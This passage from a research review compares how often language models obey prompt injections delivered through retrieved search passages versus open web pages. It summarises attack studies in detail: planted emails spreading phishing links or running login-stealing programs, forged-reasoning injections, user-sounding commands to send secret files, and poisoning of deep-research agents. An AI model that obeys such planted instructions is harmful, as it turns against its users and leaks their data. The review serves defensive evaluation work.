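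This is evidence that typed injection works better than injection through outside content, at least for this kind of work. It also shows how much a test could overstate the danger of a retrieved passage or an open page if the researchers pasted the planted text into the prompt. It doesn't help rank the two, since both are outside content.

Developers' own tests don't answer this question either. Zhao and colleagues note that Anthropic's system card, its published report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, covers injection in coding, computer use and browser use. These categories describe what the agent is doing, so a rate for browser use would combine pages the user opened with pages the agent found itself.

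### Instructions from real web pages

The largest collection of injections from live websites comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 release of the public web archive Common Crawl, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. They added results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected servers, and removed pages that only discussed injection, such as tutorials and news articles. This left 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

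About 70 percent of these were in places that browsers don't display, such as code comments, descriptions meant for search engines, and HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. The share invisible to visitors rises to 87 percent when it includes text hidden by the page's design, such as tiny type or text that matches the background color.

Few of the injections were meant to steal anything, and only 13 were meant to extract confidential information. The largest group, with 8,469 injections, was meant to make the model produce garbage, such as random numbers. Another 4,093 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted material, and 3,096 were meant to make bots reveal themselves. Almost all were instructions to drop the current task and do something else, and 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of the collection.

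The researchers tested whether models would comply with injections by sampling 100 different ones and asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. This setup is open-page injection in this report's terms. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The formats were plain text with only the words, the HTML code, the raw response (the HTML plus the HTTP headers), and a snapshot (a structured description of the page as a browser displays it).

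Models followed the injection in 3.9 percent of trials with plain text, 1.1 percent with HTML, 1.1 percent with snapshots and 0.2 percent with raw responses. The paper also gives a peak of 8 percent, but this covers only the three smallest models reading plain text, so it is not a fair figure for comparing formats. The other groups of models followed 2.4 to 3.4 percent of the injections in plain text.

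The longer formats look safer partly because models failed to answer in some trials. About 20 percent of the HTML trials and 26 percent of the raw-response trials ended in errors, mostly because the input was too long for the model. Leaving out the failed trials raises the rate to about 1.4 percent for HTML and about 0.3 percent for raw responses. Plain text is still the riskiest format, at nearly three times the rate for HTML.

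The percentages may also depend on whether the injection reached the model, not only on whether the model followed it. Only the raw response contains the HTTP headers, and converting a page to plain text normally removes comments in the code. If the sample included injections in headers or comments, some of the plain-text trials had no injection for the model to follow. The compliance rate for the injections that survived the conversion would then be higher than 3.9 percent.

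GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, the two models whose size is not public, followed an injection in 5 of 800 trials and pointed one out in about a quarter of the trials. In six trials across all the models, the model recognised the injection but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

The study measures how far current models follow the injections already on the web when somebody asks for a summary, and the low rates are reassuring for that case. The 3.9 percent figure shouldn't be taken as the compliance rate for open pages in general, because a determined attacker would write more effective injections. Most of those in the study were stock phrases that nobody had tuned to a particular model, and many of the people who wrote them wanted to annoy a scraper rather than deceive a reader.

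An attacker who can design part of the page may succeed much more often. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tests attacks that try to make an agent operating a website click on something. One experiment used the same ordinary request with 35 pairs of injections, each pair a button and a link. Against both GPT-OSS-120B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 46 percent of the buttons and 6 percent of the links succeeded. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 66 and 9 percent. Changing a link to a button raised the success rate more than sevenfold, even though all of these injections were on web pages. A comparison between open pages and retrieved passages would have to control for this, because text stored as a passage has no buttons.

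### Orders that arrive through search

Chang and colleagues planted a document containing their order to answer every question with "Yes" and the tokens that helped it rank, then gave the search results to 11 openly available models. These were versions of Vicuna (2023), Llama 3 (2024) and Qwen3 (2025), with up to 32 billion parameters. An attack counted as successful if the model answered "Yes" with the planted document in the collection but not without it. For almost every combination of model and collection, the attack succeeded on most questions, and often on nearly all.

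These are end-to-end rates, but they are close to compliance rates because search nearly always found the planted document. The success rate was lower on MS MARCO, where search found the document less often. Models with additional training in following instructions generally followed the planted instructions more often. Larger models were no safer than smaller ones.

The result shows that one passage among five can control an older or smaller model's answer. It is weak evidence about the assistants most people use, because none of the 11 models tested was a leading commercial model at the time, and answering "Yes" is odd but harmless.

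Chang and colleagues tested an email assistant on the Enron mailbox using GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, and repeated each experiment five times. The planted email was meant to make the assistant give a fixed answer, spread a phishing link, write to all the user's contacts or run a program that stole the user's login keys.

This experiment comes closer than most to isolating the effect of search. In one condition, the researchers assumed the planted text would reach the model. In another, the assistant had to find the planted email with its search tool, and it did so at least 98 percent of the time. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

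| What the planted email tried to achieve | GPT-4o, arrival assumed | GPT-4o, found by search | GPT-4o-mini, arrival assumed | GPT-4o-mini, found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed answer | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A phishing link in an outgoing email | 77 | 66 | 87 | 64 |
| A copy of the injection in an outgoing email | 1 | 0 | 83 | 46 |
| An email to every contact | 100 | 92 | 47 | 58 |
| Running the program, one agent | 2 | 4 | 4 | 26 |
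| Running the program, several agents working together | 58 | 72 | 54 | 42 |

The rates in the "found by search" columns are higher in four of the twelve comparisons, lower in seven and equal in one, which is not the pattern we would expect if models trusted text more because it came from a search. Several of the gaps are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. With GPT-4o and several agents, for instance, the rates of 58 and 72 percent had standard deviations of 18 and 16 points. The two clearest differences, both in GPT-4o-mini, go in opposite directions. Search lowered the rate for copying the injection from 83 to 46 percent but raised the rate for running the program from 4 to 26 percent.

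The comparison is imperfect because the email that search had to find also began with ten extra tokens tuned to make it rank highly, which could have made the injected instruction more or less convincing. When Chang and colleagues also added the user's question to the email, GPT-4o's rate with several agents rose to 80 percent, and its rate for the fixed answer rose from 2 to 16 percent. Search found both versions of the email every time, so the increases must have come from the email's content or from chance.

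Chang and colleagues conclude that tests which assume the injected text reaches the model can either underestimate or overestimate the risk. Their figures support this, but not the stronger claim that an instruction is more persuasive when it arrives through search. The attacker's goal mattered far more than how the email arrived. With a single agent and an email found by search, the attack success rate against GPT-4o ranged from 0 percent for copying the injection to 92 percent for writing to every contact.

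### False claims are a different test

Search assistants can also go wrong without receiving any instruction, for example by repeating a web page's claim that a dangerous treatment works. In that case the model has misjudged a source, which is different from following an injection and letting the source change its task. Some of the highest rates in research on search assistants combine both kinds of failure.

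In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in three kinds of search assistant. For each question, the assistant received real search results plus one unreliable website that a language model had written for the test. The site appeared only in the first search, so an assistant that searched again could find better sources. There were 300 test cases, 60 each for prompt injection, harmful output, biased material, advertising and misinformation.

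The highest success rate was 90.5 percent, for GPT-4.1-mini in the simplest kind of assistant, which searches for the user's exact words and answers from the results. This rate covers all five groups, so it doesn't measure how often the model obeyed planted instructions. Dong and colleagues found that misinformation that is hard to verify was the greatest threat of the five. Assistants built on GPT-5 did much better and still gave helpful answers.

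How Dong and colleagues chose their cases also affects the rates. They first tried each case on a baseline assistant and kept it only if the unreliable site could produce the intended bad result, since a case that can't work on any assistant doesn't test safety. This filter is reasonable for finding weaknesses, but it makes the success rate higher than it would be for a random selection of bad websites. On the other hand, they used the same site against every assistant and didn't ask for it to be persuasive, so an attacker with a particular target might do better.

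A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that ordinary search results can change answers too. Dong and colleagues asked an assistant 1,000 health questions with and without search. In 46 cases, turning search on changed the answer from yes to no or the reverse, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment. Injection studies that only look for changed answers could count shifts like these as successful injections, so they need to compare against the same search results without the planted text.

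Chang and colleagues separately tested false claims and found that a single tuned document misled Llama 2, a 2023 model, on 58 percent of factual questions. Korn's passages also made false claims. These results matter to anyone who relies on a search assistant, but they can't show whether a model follows instructions more readily when they arrive in a retrieved passage.

The table lists the tests of planted instructions first and ends with *SAFESEARCH*, which combines instructions with false claims and other problems.

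| Study | Carrier | Models | Task | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | 16 kinds of content, including web pages and documents | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Ordinary requests to an agent | A string in the answer or an attempted action | Web pages 4.4–5.1%, documents 5.5–7.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Email, text file, fetched web post | Five models from early 2026 | Ordinary requests to an agent with real tools | A completed harmful action | Email 2–20%, file 0–50%, web post 0–20% |
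| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Source document or end of the prompt | Several | Writing compliance documents | The attacker's intended effect | Document 57.0%, prompt 73.2% |
| *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* | Web page in four formats | 13, including GPT-5.4 | Summarising the page | Following the injection instead of the request | Plain text 3.9%, other formats 0.2–1.1% |
| *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* | Web page that the agent operates | Three models in the paired test | One ordinary request | A click on the planted item | Buttons 46–66%, links 6–9% |
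| Chang and colleagues, question answering | Retrieved passage | 11 open models from 2023 to 2025 | Answering questions | The answer "Yes" | Often close to 100% |
| Chang and colleagues, mailbox | Email found by search | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Answering questions with the help of a mailbox | From a fixed answer to running a program | 0–92%, depending on the goal |
| Dong and colleagues | One unreliable site among real search results | 17 | Answering questions | An unsafe answer, including false claims | Up to 90.5% over five kinds of risk |

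## What would make a model follow an instruction in a retrieved passage?

There is no direct comparison of retrieved passages and open pages, so the best remaining evidence is about how search changes what the model sees. A search system passes on only text that matches the question. It cuts that text out of its page, presents it as evidence and puts it next to other passages. Any of these steps might make a model more likely to follow planted instructions. Developers try to counter this by training models to ignore instructions in outside material. Researchers have tested several of these influences, but often on web pages or single documents, so many of the results apply to open pages as well.

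### Text that fits the question

Search filters out most text unrelated to the question, which is why, in tests by Chang and colleagues, the planted instruction that had not been adapted for search was never retrieved. Planted text that is retrieved will usually be in a passage on the user's topic. If models follow instructions more readily when they fit the task, retrieved injections should succeed more often.

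*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the attacker's goal matters. In the paper's example, a user asks for a public announcement of a workshop, based on planning notes that say it starts at 10 a.m. An attacker who can add to the notes might order the assistant to drop the announcement and print an unrelated word, or to write the announcement with an 11 a.m. start. The paper calls the altered announcement a *near target*, because it still looks like an answer to the request.

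For each task, a language model started from a correct answer and wrote wrong or harmful variants, with instructions meant to produce them. Models and people confirmed that the variants were wrong or harmful. Seven models then did tasks from ten language datasets and two agent benchmarks. Each task allowed three attacks, and the attacker succeeded if at least one worked. Errors that a model also made without an attack didn't count.

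Injections with near targets succeeded more often than those with fixed, unrelated goals on all seven models. On the language tasks, the success rate was 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for unrelated goals, and 1.7 to 17.3 points higher for harmful answers. The gap was large even for Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained specifically to resist prompt injection. Its rate was 3.2 percent for unrelated goals, 18.4 percent for harmful near targets and 36.7 percent for wrong answers.

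The instructions differed in wording as well as in goals, so wording may explain some of the gap. The model that wrote the attacks also saw the user's request and a correct answer, whereas a real attacker has to guess. Guessing the request is easier when the model finds the text through search, because a passage about quiet hotel rooms mostly comes up when someone has asked about them. Someone who plants text on a hotel's page doesn't know whether a visitor with the page open will ask for a summary, a translation or the price of breakfast.

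In an older experiment, *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) gave eight models a question and a search result that contained the answer. They added to the search result either a different question that the same text could answer or an unrelated task, such as writing a haiku. The related question usually reduced accuracy on the user's question more than the unrelated task did. The difference was especially large for two models with 13 billion parameters and very small for those with 7 billion. The experiment measured the fall in accuracy, so it doesn't show how often the models wrote the haiku.

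An attacker can also make an unrelated instruction seem to fit by adding text that leads gradually to it from the document's subject, as in *TopicAttack* (2025). This transition made the instruction's words easier for the model to predict. An attacker could write the same kind of transition on a page that the user opens. The paper also found that attacks succeeded more often when the injected instruction received more *attention* relative to the user's instruction, including against two kinds of protective training. Attention is the set of weights a model uses to draw on earlier tokens. This is a correlation, so the extra attention may not have caused the success.

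*Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in tests that altered web-browsing agents' stored task plans. During a recipe search, a bare order to send the user's address to a stranger typically failed because the planning model compared each step with the user's request. Orders disguised as a logical next step succeeded up to three times as often as unrelated ones. This figure is only a rough guide, because the paper also gives "up to 3x" for altered plans compared with ordinary injections. The results may also differ for web pages, since an agent has more reason to trust its own plan.

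Models could follow injected instructions at a higher rate in retrieved passages than in open pages because search selects relevant texts, even if models treat both sources identically. Suppose attackers plant 100 texts. Ninety are crude and work 2 percent of the time, and ten fit the user's task and work 30 percent of the time. If users open all 100 pages, the model follows 4.8 of the texts on average, or 4.8 percent. Now suppose search retrieves only nine of the well-fitted texts and one crude one. The model follows 2.72 of those ten on average, or 27.2 percent. The rate is more than five times as high, although fewer attacks succeed. A higher compliance rate for injections that arrive through search would not show that models are more likely to follow the same instruction when it arrives that way.

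### Text without its surroundings

Extracting a page's text and cutting it into passages can remove signs that a stranger wrote the planted text, such as the heading above the hotel review. Many assistants also convert open pages to plain text, which removes many of the same signs. Any effect of lost layout would therefore apply to both retrieved passages and open pages, though only retrieved text is also cut into passages. In the study of injections from live websites, models followed more injections in plain text than in HTML, but the two formats also differ in length.

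Cutting a page into passages normally makes planted text only slightly more prominent, because the model receives several passages at once. An order of 100 characters is about 1 percent of a 9,000-character page. It is 10 percent of a single 1,000-character passage, but less than 2 percent of the retrieved text when the model receives six passages of that length.

The survey *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) describes a different danger. The software can fit only a limited amount of text, so a long or repetitive passage can push out better evidence, and a cut at a fixed length can remove part of what the model needed. Each document may look harmless when checked alone. To find out whether cutting makes models more likely to follow planted instructions, researchers would need to show a model the same planted passage in the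 same position, with and without its heading and neighbouring text. The comparison of page formats doesn't do this.

### Text presented as evidence

RAG software usually tells the model to base its answer on the retrieved passages. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research, gives this reliance on retrieved text as the main reason indirect injection succeeds. It states that RAG systems "assign higher weight to retrieved context" and credits Greshake and colleagues with finding that retrieved content often overrides the system's original instructions.

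If this were right, it would be the clearest reason to expect models to obey retrieved passages more than open pages. But Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks without measuring any such weight, and in their Bing Chat tests the planted text was on a page open in the browser. Ahmed and colleagues similarly claim that models often trust retrieved content implicitly because it arrives through the system's own search, but they too cite a source without measuring the effect.

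"Weight" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a model prefers a retrieved fact to what it learned in training, which is the purpose of RAG, that it gives the retrieved tokens more attention, or that it gives instructions in retrieved text more authority than the user's. The claim depends on the third meaning, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. Even the findings on attention don't show that models give more of it to retrieved text in general. In *TopicAttack*, attention varied with how the attack was written, and Mu and colleagues themselves list a study that found unusually high attention on malicious passages in particular.

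Some research has found that models' safety training worked less well when harmful text appeared as reference material. This is a reason to suspect that the way a passage is introduced affects whether a model follows instructions in it. To test this, researchers would have to introduce the same planted text once as evidence for an answer and once as the page the user is viewing.

The best evidence on how models infer who is speaking comes from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026). The researchers put identical web text inside the tags that chat software uses for five roles, such as "user" and "tool". They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to tell from the model's internal activity which role's tags surrounded a token. Because the text was the same for every role, the probe could learn only from differences that the tags caused in that activity.

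When real user messages were labeled as tool output, the probe still put the probability that the text came from a user at 76 to 88 percent across four models. It never put the probability of tool output above 20 percent. These models internally represent text that sounds like a user much as they represent text that comes from one, whatever its label.

To test whether this predicts obedience, Ye and colleagues wrote 212 templates around the same command to send a secret file to an outside server. Some templates falsely stated that the user had written the command. The researchers put the templates into randomly chosen web pages and had an agent summarise the pages. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2 percent of the time in the group where the probe scored the command as least like a user's, and 70 percent in the group where it scored the command as most like one. Because the command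 was always the same, what it asked for can't explain the difference. The pattern also held after the researchers controlled for the role each template claimed.

These attacks worked on web pages that an agent was summarising, without the added authority of a search engine. A retrieved passage could exploit the same weakness, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it would work better. Text written to match a question often repeats the user's words, so it might sound more like the user, but the experiment didn't test this. The experiment does give some reason to think that a missing heading matters, because plain statements about who wrote a text changed how the model represented it.

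### Other passages and the order they come in

Text planted in a search result competes with passages from other sources, which may agree with each other, while text planted on an open page competes only with the rest of that page. De Stefano and colleagues found that attacks did worse when several documents contained the correct information, but their attacks made false claims, so the finding may not apply to planted instructions that don't.

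Clean passages should protect users less against orders than against false claims. Five passages that describe a hotel as quiet contradict a claim that it is noisy, but none of them contradicts an order to email the guest's address to a stranger. The exception is an order to state a wrong fact, such as the 11 a.m. start, which other passages could correct. This reasoning is based on what the passages contain and still needs to be tested in an experiment.

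The number of planted passages also matters. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that search repeatedly while working on a task, cites an experiment in which five planted documents made RAG systems give the attacker's answer 90 percent of the time. If a system reads only five or six passages, planted text might be almost all it reads, so the figure is a poor guide to what one planted passage can do. The survey also notes that each additional search is another chance to retrieve planted text. This raises the reach rate but not the compliance rate.

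Greshake and colleagues found that instructions in a code comment could change the suggestions made by GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, but worked much less well inside larger applications. This may be because the instructions compete with the surrounding code for influence over the model. But Copilot's method of choosing text for its context was secret, so it isn't clear whether the model ignored the instructions or never received them.

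The position of the planted text strongly affected the models of 2023. Li and colleagues put the added question at the start, middle or end of the search result and found that it did the most damage at the end. For the weaker models, the damage grew steadily as the added question moved from start to end. Moving the user's question below the search result generally reduced the damage, although not for GPT-3.5-Turbo. These models seem to have given too much importance to whatever they read last.

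Later results are mixed. In Yin and colleagues' shopping experiment, moving an edited listing later in the input helped it with the reranker but hurt it with the answering model. Ye and colleagues found that position also affects how a model represents the operator's instructions. The probe scored later tokens as less like part of those instructions, and adding the operator's tags made no difference. Planted text near the start of the context might therefore gain some authority from its position.

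Neither retrieved passages nor open pages have a general advantage from the position of the injected instruction. An attacker who controls an open page can choose where on the page to put the instruction, while the software decides which passages come before and after a retrieved one.

### Training models to ignore instructions in outside text

Developers train models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*. The operator's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in a web page, document or search result. The model can use outside text as information but should not follow instructions in it.

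Current models resist familiar attacks well. When Ye and colleagues hid an ordinary injection in a web page, all but one of the models they tested followed it in 0 to 2 percent of cases. The exception, a small open model called gpt-oss-20b, followed it in 26 percent. When the researchers added forged reasoning, which is text that imitates the reasoning a model writes before answering, success rates rose to between 56 and 70 percent on all the models.

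The style of the forged reasoning mattered more than its logic. In a separate test with harmful requests typed into a chat, absurd justifications worked 60 percent of the time and plausible ones 63 percent. Rewriting the forged reasoning to make the same argument without sounding like the model cut the success rate from 61 to 10 percent.

Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injections by remembering known attacks, and do not reliably recognise where text comes from. The results for Meta-SecAlign-70B fit this conclusion, since it rejected nearly all the unrelated goals but accepted many near targets. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) tests attacks on Jev, a system that produces probabilities for decisions, and its results also fit. Adding a standard order to ignore all earlier instructions lowered the attacker's chances on average. They fell considerably in a minority of cases and hardly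 changed in most.

In 2023, the same kind of wording had helped attackers. Li and colleagues found that it did the most harm to the three models that were otherwise the most robust. The change would make sense if developers had since trained models to reject such phrases, but the two experiments differ too much to prove that they did.

The evidence still doesn't fully support the conclusion about memory. The probes covered four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may represent sources better. A model can also represent a command as the user's and still refuse it, for instance because sending a secret file to a stranger looks dangerous.

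Training should protect equally against instructions in retrieved passages and in open pages when both arrive with the "tool" label. Simple RAG software doesn't always use that label. It may paste the passages and the question into one user message, or put the passages under the operator's label, as Kaya and colleagues found in some chatbot plugins. In those products, the instruction hierarchy would give planted text more authority than it should have. The same would happen in software that pasted an open page into the user's message. The probe results suggest that labels matter less than style, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

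### Which causes have the best support

The table ranks the causes by the strength of the evidence that they change compliance, strongest first. It splits framing into the style of the planted text and the way the software presents that text, because the evidence for the two is so different.

| Cause | Does it change compliance? | Does it favor retrieved passages over open pages? |
|---|---|---|
| Text that sounds like the user or the model | Strong evidence, including a test with one fixed command | No evidence that it does |
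| A goal close to the user's task | Strong evidence on seven models, though wording changed too | Plausible, because search filters out off-topic text |
| Training on instruction priority | Good evidence for familiar attacks, mostly from low success rates on trained models | Only where the software labels retrieved text as the user's or operator's |
| Position in the context | Clear effect in 2023 models, mixed results since | No consistent direction |
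| Agreement among clean passages | Evidence for false claims, only plausible for orders | Would work against retrieved passages |
| Loss of surrounding text | Some evidence from page formats, only plausible for cutting | Only plausible |
| Presentation as evidence to rely on | Only plausible | Only plausible, despite the survey's claim |

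## Why are retrieved-passage injections harder to predict and test?

Testing an injection on an open page takes one document and one request. The tester loads the page, asks for a summary and checks whether the model follows the planted text, repeating the request because the model's answers vary. Real users will ask other things, and the page may have new comments on the next visit, but the tester can inspect everything the model will read.

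When an injection relies on retrieval, the same planted text can work for one question and fail for another. The outcome depends on how the user words the question, what else is in the collection at the time, the embedding model, where the system splits the page into passages, how many passages it keeps, the reranker and the answering model.

A small change to a page, or a different embedding model, can determine whether a search retrieves planted text. In one test by Chang and colleagues, a search using OpenAI's embedding model retrieved the planted text for about 80 percent of queries when the words tuned for search came first. The rate fell to almost zero when the researchers moved those words to position 20. With most of the other embedding models, the rate stayed above 50 percent wherever the words were. A site owner who adds a line at the top of a page could therefore disable such an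 attack without knowing it, and an operator who changes the embedding model could make it work again.

### How many compromises to expect

Count it as a compromise each time planted text reaches the model and the model follows it. The expected number of compromises, meaning the average over many repetitions, is

expected compromises = Σ (times asked × reach rate × compliance rate)

where Σ means adding up the result for every different query. For an open page, the calculation mostly comes down to how many people ask about the page and how often the model complies. For a search system, the sum covers every question anyone asks, and most of those questions have nothing to do with the planted text.

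The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Open page | Search system, questions on the planted topic | Search system, all other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times asked | 1,000 | 1,000 | 199,000 |
| Reach rate | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Compliance rate | 2% | 10% | – |
| Expected compromises | 20 | 50 | 0 |

The search system has more compromises than the open page, but they are scattered among 200,000 answers, at a rate of one in every 4,000 answers. If a tester tries 1,000 random questions, the chance that none leads to a compromise is (1 − 1/4,000)^1,000, or about 78 percent. The tester would probably conclude that the system was clean.

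In this example, the tester would need about 12,000 random questions for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one compromise, compared with about 150 summaries of the open page. But a tester who knew the planted topic would need only about 60 questions, because one in twenty questions on that topic leads to a compromise. The retrieved injection would then be easier to find than the one on the open page.

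Each of those 60 questions would need different wording, because repeating one question tests the model's compliance repeatedly but the search only once. A simple search system always returns the same passages for the same question, so a reach rate of 50 percent means that half of the wordings always bring up the planted text and the other half never do.

### Why reach and compliance can't be measured separately

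Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, use the same multiplication for *deep-research agents*, which plan a piece of research, run many searches and write a long report with sources. They simulated adding a short promotional text to pages that such agents already use, such as Reddit threads. The text made a claim but gave no instructions. They calculated the chance that a report mentions the promoted product by multiplying the chance that the search returns the altered text by the chance of a mention when it does.

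According to the paper's abstract, agents retrieved the altered text in 57 to 76 percent of runs and cited it in 38 to 51 percent of reports. The introduction, however, gives 38 to 51 percent as the rate of mentions among only those runs in which the search returned the text. If the introduction is right, only between 22 percent (0.57 × 0.38) and 39 percent (0.76 × 0.51) of all runs led to a mention.

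A bigger problem arises when researchers measure compliance by putting the planted text into the context themselves. Reach and compliance both depend on the wording, and wording that increases one can reduce the other. In the shopping experiment by Yin and colleagues, a standard order to obey the attacker made a listing harder to find, while text that repeated the shopper's query made it easier.

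Suppose a blunt order reaches the model in 10 percent of queries, and the model obeys it in 40 percent of those cases. An order blended into a hotel review reaches the model in 80 percent of queries, and the model obeys it in 15 percent of those cases. The blunt order then succeeds in 4 percent of queries and the blended one in 12 percent. Someone who multiplied the 80 percent from a study of search by the 40 percent from a study of compliance would predict 32 percent, far above the actual rate for either order.

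In one version of Chang and colleagues' mailbox experiment, the planted email began with the user's question instead of tuned words, and search didn't always find it. As a check, the table compares the measured success rate with the reach rate in that version multiplied by the compliance rate when arrival was assumed. All figures are percentages.

| Attacker's goal and model | Reach rate | Compliance, arrival assumed | Predicted success | Measured success |
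|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing link, GPT-4o | 56 | 77 | 43 | 38 |
| Phishing link, GPT-4o-mini | 63 | 87 | 55 | 51 |
| Email to every contact, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 47 | 47 | 64 |
| Fixed answer, GPT-4o | 100 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| Running a program, one agent, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 4 | 4 | 18 |

For the phishing link, a test that assumed the email was retrieved would have overstated the risk, because search often missed it. Multiplying that test's result by the reach rate corrects most of the error. In the other three rows, search always found the email and the attack succeeded more often than predicted, so the same test would have understated the risk. The added question may have made the injected order look more relevant to the task. The gap for emailing every contact could be chance, since both rates varied by well over ten points between repeated runs. In the seven comparisons not in the table,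 the prediction was within eight points of the measured rate.

The attacker's goal also affected the reach rate. With the user's question added, search found the email every time for most goals, but only 56 or 63 percent of the time for the phishing link. Chang and colleagues explain that the instructions for some goals are less similar to what users ask. A reach rate measured with one instruction therefore may not hold for another on the same page.

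### Text that waits

Ahmed and colleagues point out that an attacker can plant text long before anyone asks the question that retrieves it. Zhang and colleagues describe a harmless case in which Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, recommended putting glue in pizza sauce. The source was an 11-year-old Reddit joke, which was written before such products existed and was not meant to attack a language model.

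A test that finds no successful injection in March is weak evidence about June, because every factor in the formula can change even if the planted text doesn't. New documents can raise the score that the text has to beat, and deleting documents can lower it. A local festival could multiply the number of people asking about quiet hotels. If the operator switches to another answering model, the compliance rate changes immediately.

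Stored copies make injections harder to investigate. An investigator who opens the live page after the hotel has deleted the planted review will find nothing wrong, even if the search system is still using its own copy. A site can also mislead investigators on purpose. In their survey *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that a site can recognise an AI system's requests and send it a different page from the one people see. None of the 34 studies they reviewed had examined this specifically.

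Stored copies can spoil experiments too. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) compares answers to the same question with clean pages alone and with three sets of planted pages added. Each condition has its own search index and cache, a temporary store of fetched pages. If the conditions shared a cache, a planted page fetched in one could turn up in the clean one and make the attack look weaker than it was.

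Some agents also save notes for use in later conversations. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies planted text that gets into those notes and takes effect later. Its main results assume that the agent retrieves the planted note, and a separate analysis covers the whole process. In the simplest setup, which the paper calls the most common, the software puts every saved note into the context, so a planted note always reaches the model. The delay still makes such an attack hard to trace.

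### Agents whose first results shape the next search

A simple RAG system searches once for each question. An agent may search dozens of times and choose each query after reading the earlier results. *SoK* describes this as a loop. At step t, the agent has a working memory, Mₜ, which starts with the user's question. Based on what is in Mₜ, the model decides whether to search, reason, use a tool or stop. If it searches, the software adds the retrieved text, oₜ, to the memory:

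Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ oₜ

The symbol ∪ means that the new memory contains everything from both. The next query depends on Mₜ₊₁, and so on everything the agent has retrieved so far, including any planted text. The model's choices are also partly random, so two runs of the same question can lead to different searches. The reach rate therefore no longer depends only on the question and the collection.

An agent can find many more relevant documents by running extra searches. *When Connectivity Misleads* (2026) measured this without any attack, using an agent that answered 830 difficult questions. The agent's top results had included 26.5 percent of the relevant documents after the first search and 73.9 percent by the end of its exploration. A planted page on the right topic would presumably get extra chances to be retrieved too, and a test that stopped after one search would miss those later chances.

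Getting a planted document to an agent once may achieve little, though, because the agent can keep searching and find better sources. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *KidnapRAG* on openly available models with 32 to 70 billion parameters. They gave every attack five planted documents for each search the agent was likely to make and matched the documents to those searches in the same way, so differences in success should come mainly from what the documents did once the agent found them. Ordinary attacks tried to change the answer directly, while the new attack used documents that led the agent to search for more planted documents.

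The ordinary attacks in the main results produced the attacker's answer in at most 10 percent of cases against WebThinker, an agent framework for models trained to reason at length. The new attack did so in 23 to 57 percent. Against ReAct, an older and simpler framework, the ordinary attacks succeeded in 0 to 46 percent of cases and the new attack in 39 to 78 percent. Choi and colleagues write that existing attacks largely fail against agents. This fits the WebThinker results well but not every ReAct result, since one ordinary attack succeeded in 30 to 46 percent of cases when ReAct used the model Qwen2.5-32B.

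The new attack also relied on the attacker seeing the agent's searches beforehand, which is possible when a product displays them. An attacker who had to guess the user's question would probably do worse.

Early search results can also change how an agent divides up its work. In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source research agent that runs a first search, uses the results to list subtopics, and searches for each one. If planted documents influence that list, the later searches are more likely to find other planted documents. The documents made false or slanted claims and contained no instructions. When five of them competed with real web results, 26.4 percent of the final report's claims matched the attacker's, with more weight given to claims that shape the reader's view of the whole topic.

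That average combines very different results for different kinds of question. The figure was 14.2 percent for reports comparing methods and 35.1 percent for reports forecasting trends. Pan and colleagues expected extra rounds of research to amplify the attack, but with three planted documents the figure stayed between 13 and 16 percent at every depth they tried. In shallow research, the attacker's slant was open in the way the report presented the topic, but in deeper research it tended to turn into plain statements of fact, which a tester looking for obvious bias could miss.

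Luo and colleagues tested actual instructions alongside other attacks. Their agent had to recommend one of five invented products, using 360 ordinary web pages that a model had written for 20 product categories. The attacker added three pages promoting a product that was really third best, each ending with one sentence telling AI assistants to put it first. The agent read at least one of these pages in every run. It chose the attacker's product in 5 of 100 runs, compared with 0 when the pages lacked the sentence. When there were fewer competing pages, it chose the product in 1 of 100 runs with the sentence and 6 without it. Differences this small could easily be chance, so the planted instructions had almost no measurable effect even though they reached the agent every time.

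Another attack in the experiment used no instructions. Its planted pages introduced an invented measure of quality on which the attacker's product scored best. With the larger set of pages, two of the three models chose that product in 12.5 percent of runs after three rounds of searching and in 6.2 percent after one. That difference is too small to rule out chance, but the invented measure appeared in 95 percent of reports after three rounds and 65 percent after one. A test that checks only the final recommendation would miss most of that influence.

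### Repeating a test

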